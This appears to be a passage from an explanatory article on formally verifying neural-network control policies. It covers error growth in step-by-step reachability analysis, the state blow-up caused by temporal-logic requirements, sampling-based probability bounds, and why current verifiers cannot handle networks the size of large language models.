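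A tool can avoid the large formula by analyzing one decision at a time. It computes a region that contains every state the system could be in after the first decision, then starts the second from that region. Marzari and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Everett and colleagues from 2021. Each region is somewhat too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. If every step made the region 10% wider than necessary, it would be 6.7 times as wide as necessary after 20 steps. At some point it would include a crash that can't happen, and the proof would fail. Splitting the starting region helps, but gives the tool more regions to follow.

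Requirements in temporal logic also enlarge the model to be checked. The tool translates each requirement into an automaton, a machine that records how much of the requirement a run has met so far, and combines it with the model of the environment. If a robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton needs 2¹⁰ (1,024) states to record which it has visited. Combining it with a building model of 10,000 states gives about 10 million states. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original, which makes exact checking infeasible for large systems or long runs.

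Certificates such as Lyapunov functions avoid unrolling. But when the certificate is a neural network, a tool has to verify that network too, using the same case splits.

### Accepting a small probability of error

Some methods bound the share of inputs that break a rule instead of proving that none do. The simplest is random sampling. If at least 0.1% of inputs broke the rule, the chance of 3,000 random inputs all passing would be below 5%. So if they all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that the share is under 0.1%. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, and each sample requires running the network only once.

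The braking robot's violations cover 5% of the inputs with d ≤ 0.2, so 100 random inputs from that range would miss them all only 0.6% of the time. If the violations covered one input in a million, a 95% chance of finding one would require about 3 million samples. An exact solver would find a violation in either case if it finished.

More elaborate methods combine the techniques above with sampling or probability bounds. According to Marzari and colleagues, early examples such as PROVEN and randomised smoothing rely on restrictive assumptions about input noise or focus on classification. The more recent PT-LiRPA adds probabilistic reasoning to linear relaxation and doesn't assume a particular kind of noise, but it still checks one decision at a time.

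All such results depend on how the engineer weights the inputs. A robot may spend most of its time in a small part of the input range, and if the violations occur there, "under 0.1% of inputs" can mean a mistake every few minutes.

### Verified networks and deployed ones

The networks in the published proofs are small. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann's predicate-abstraction program, which checks safety over whole runs, began to fail on networks with two layers of 32 neurons each.

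Checks of single decisions can handle larger networks. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers, compares tools on shared networks and properties with a time limit for each query. It is useful for choosing a tool, but its solve rates are a poor guide to whether a particular policy can be verified. Participants help propose the benchmarks, which tend to be difficult but within reach of current tools. Most properties also concern one pass through a network, often for inputs close to a given example, while an expert's rule usually covers a much wider range of inputs.

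Aurora has about 1,500 weights. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the language models in the airline tests, has about 70 billion, almost 50 million times as many. Faster computers won't close this gap if the solving time doubles with every additional neuron. Llama is also a transformer, and α,β-CROWN is the only tool for transformers in Marzari and colleagues' table. It can prove that small changes to an input don't change the output, but the table doesn't list checking safety rules among its uses for transformers, and marks it as not ready for use on learned policies.

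The size of the model doesn't affect solving time when a solver checks a tool call, because the formula contains the airline's rules and the customer's situation but not the model. Similarly, XPOMCP's solving time depends on the template and the recorded beliefs, so a planner that runs a million simulations per move is no harder to analyse than one that runs a thousand, though its traces take much longer to record.
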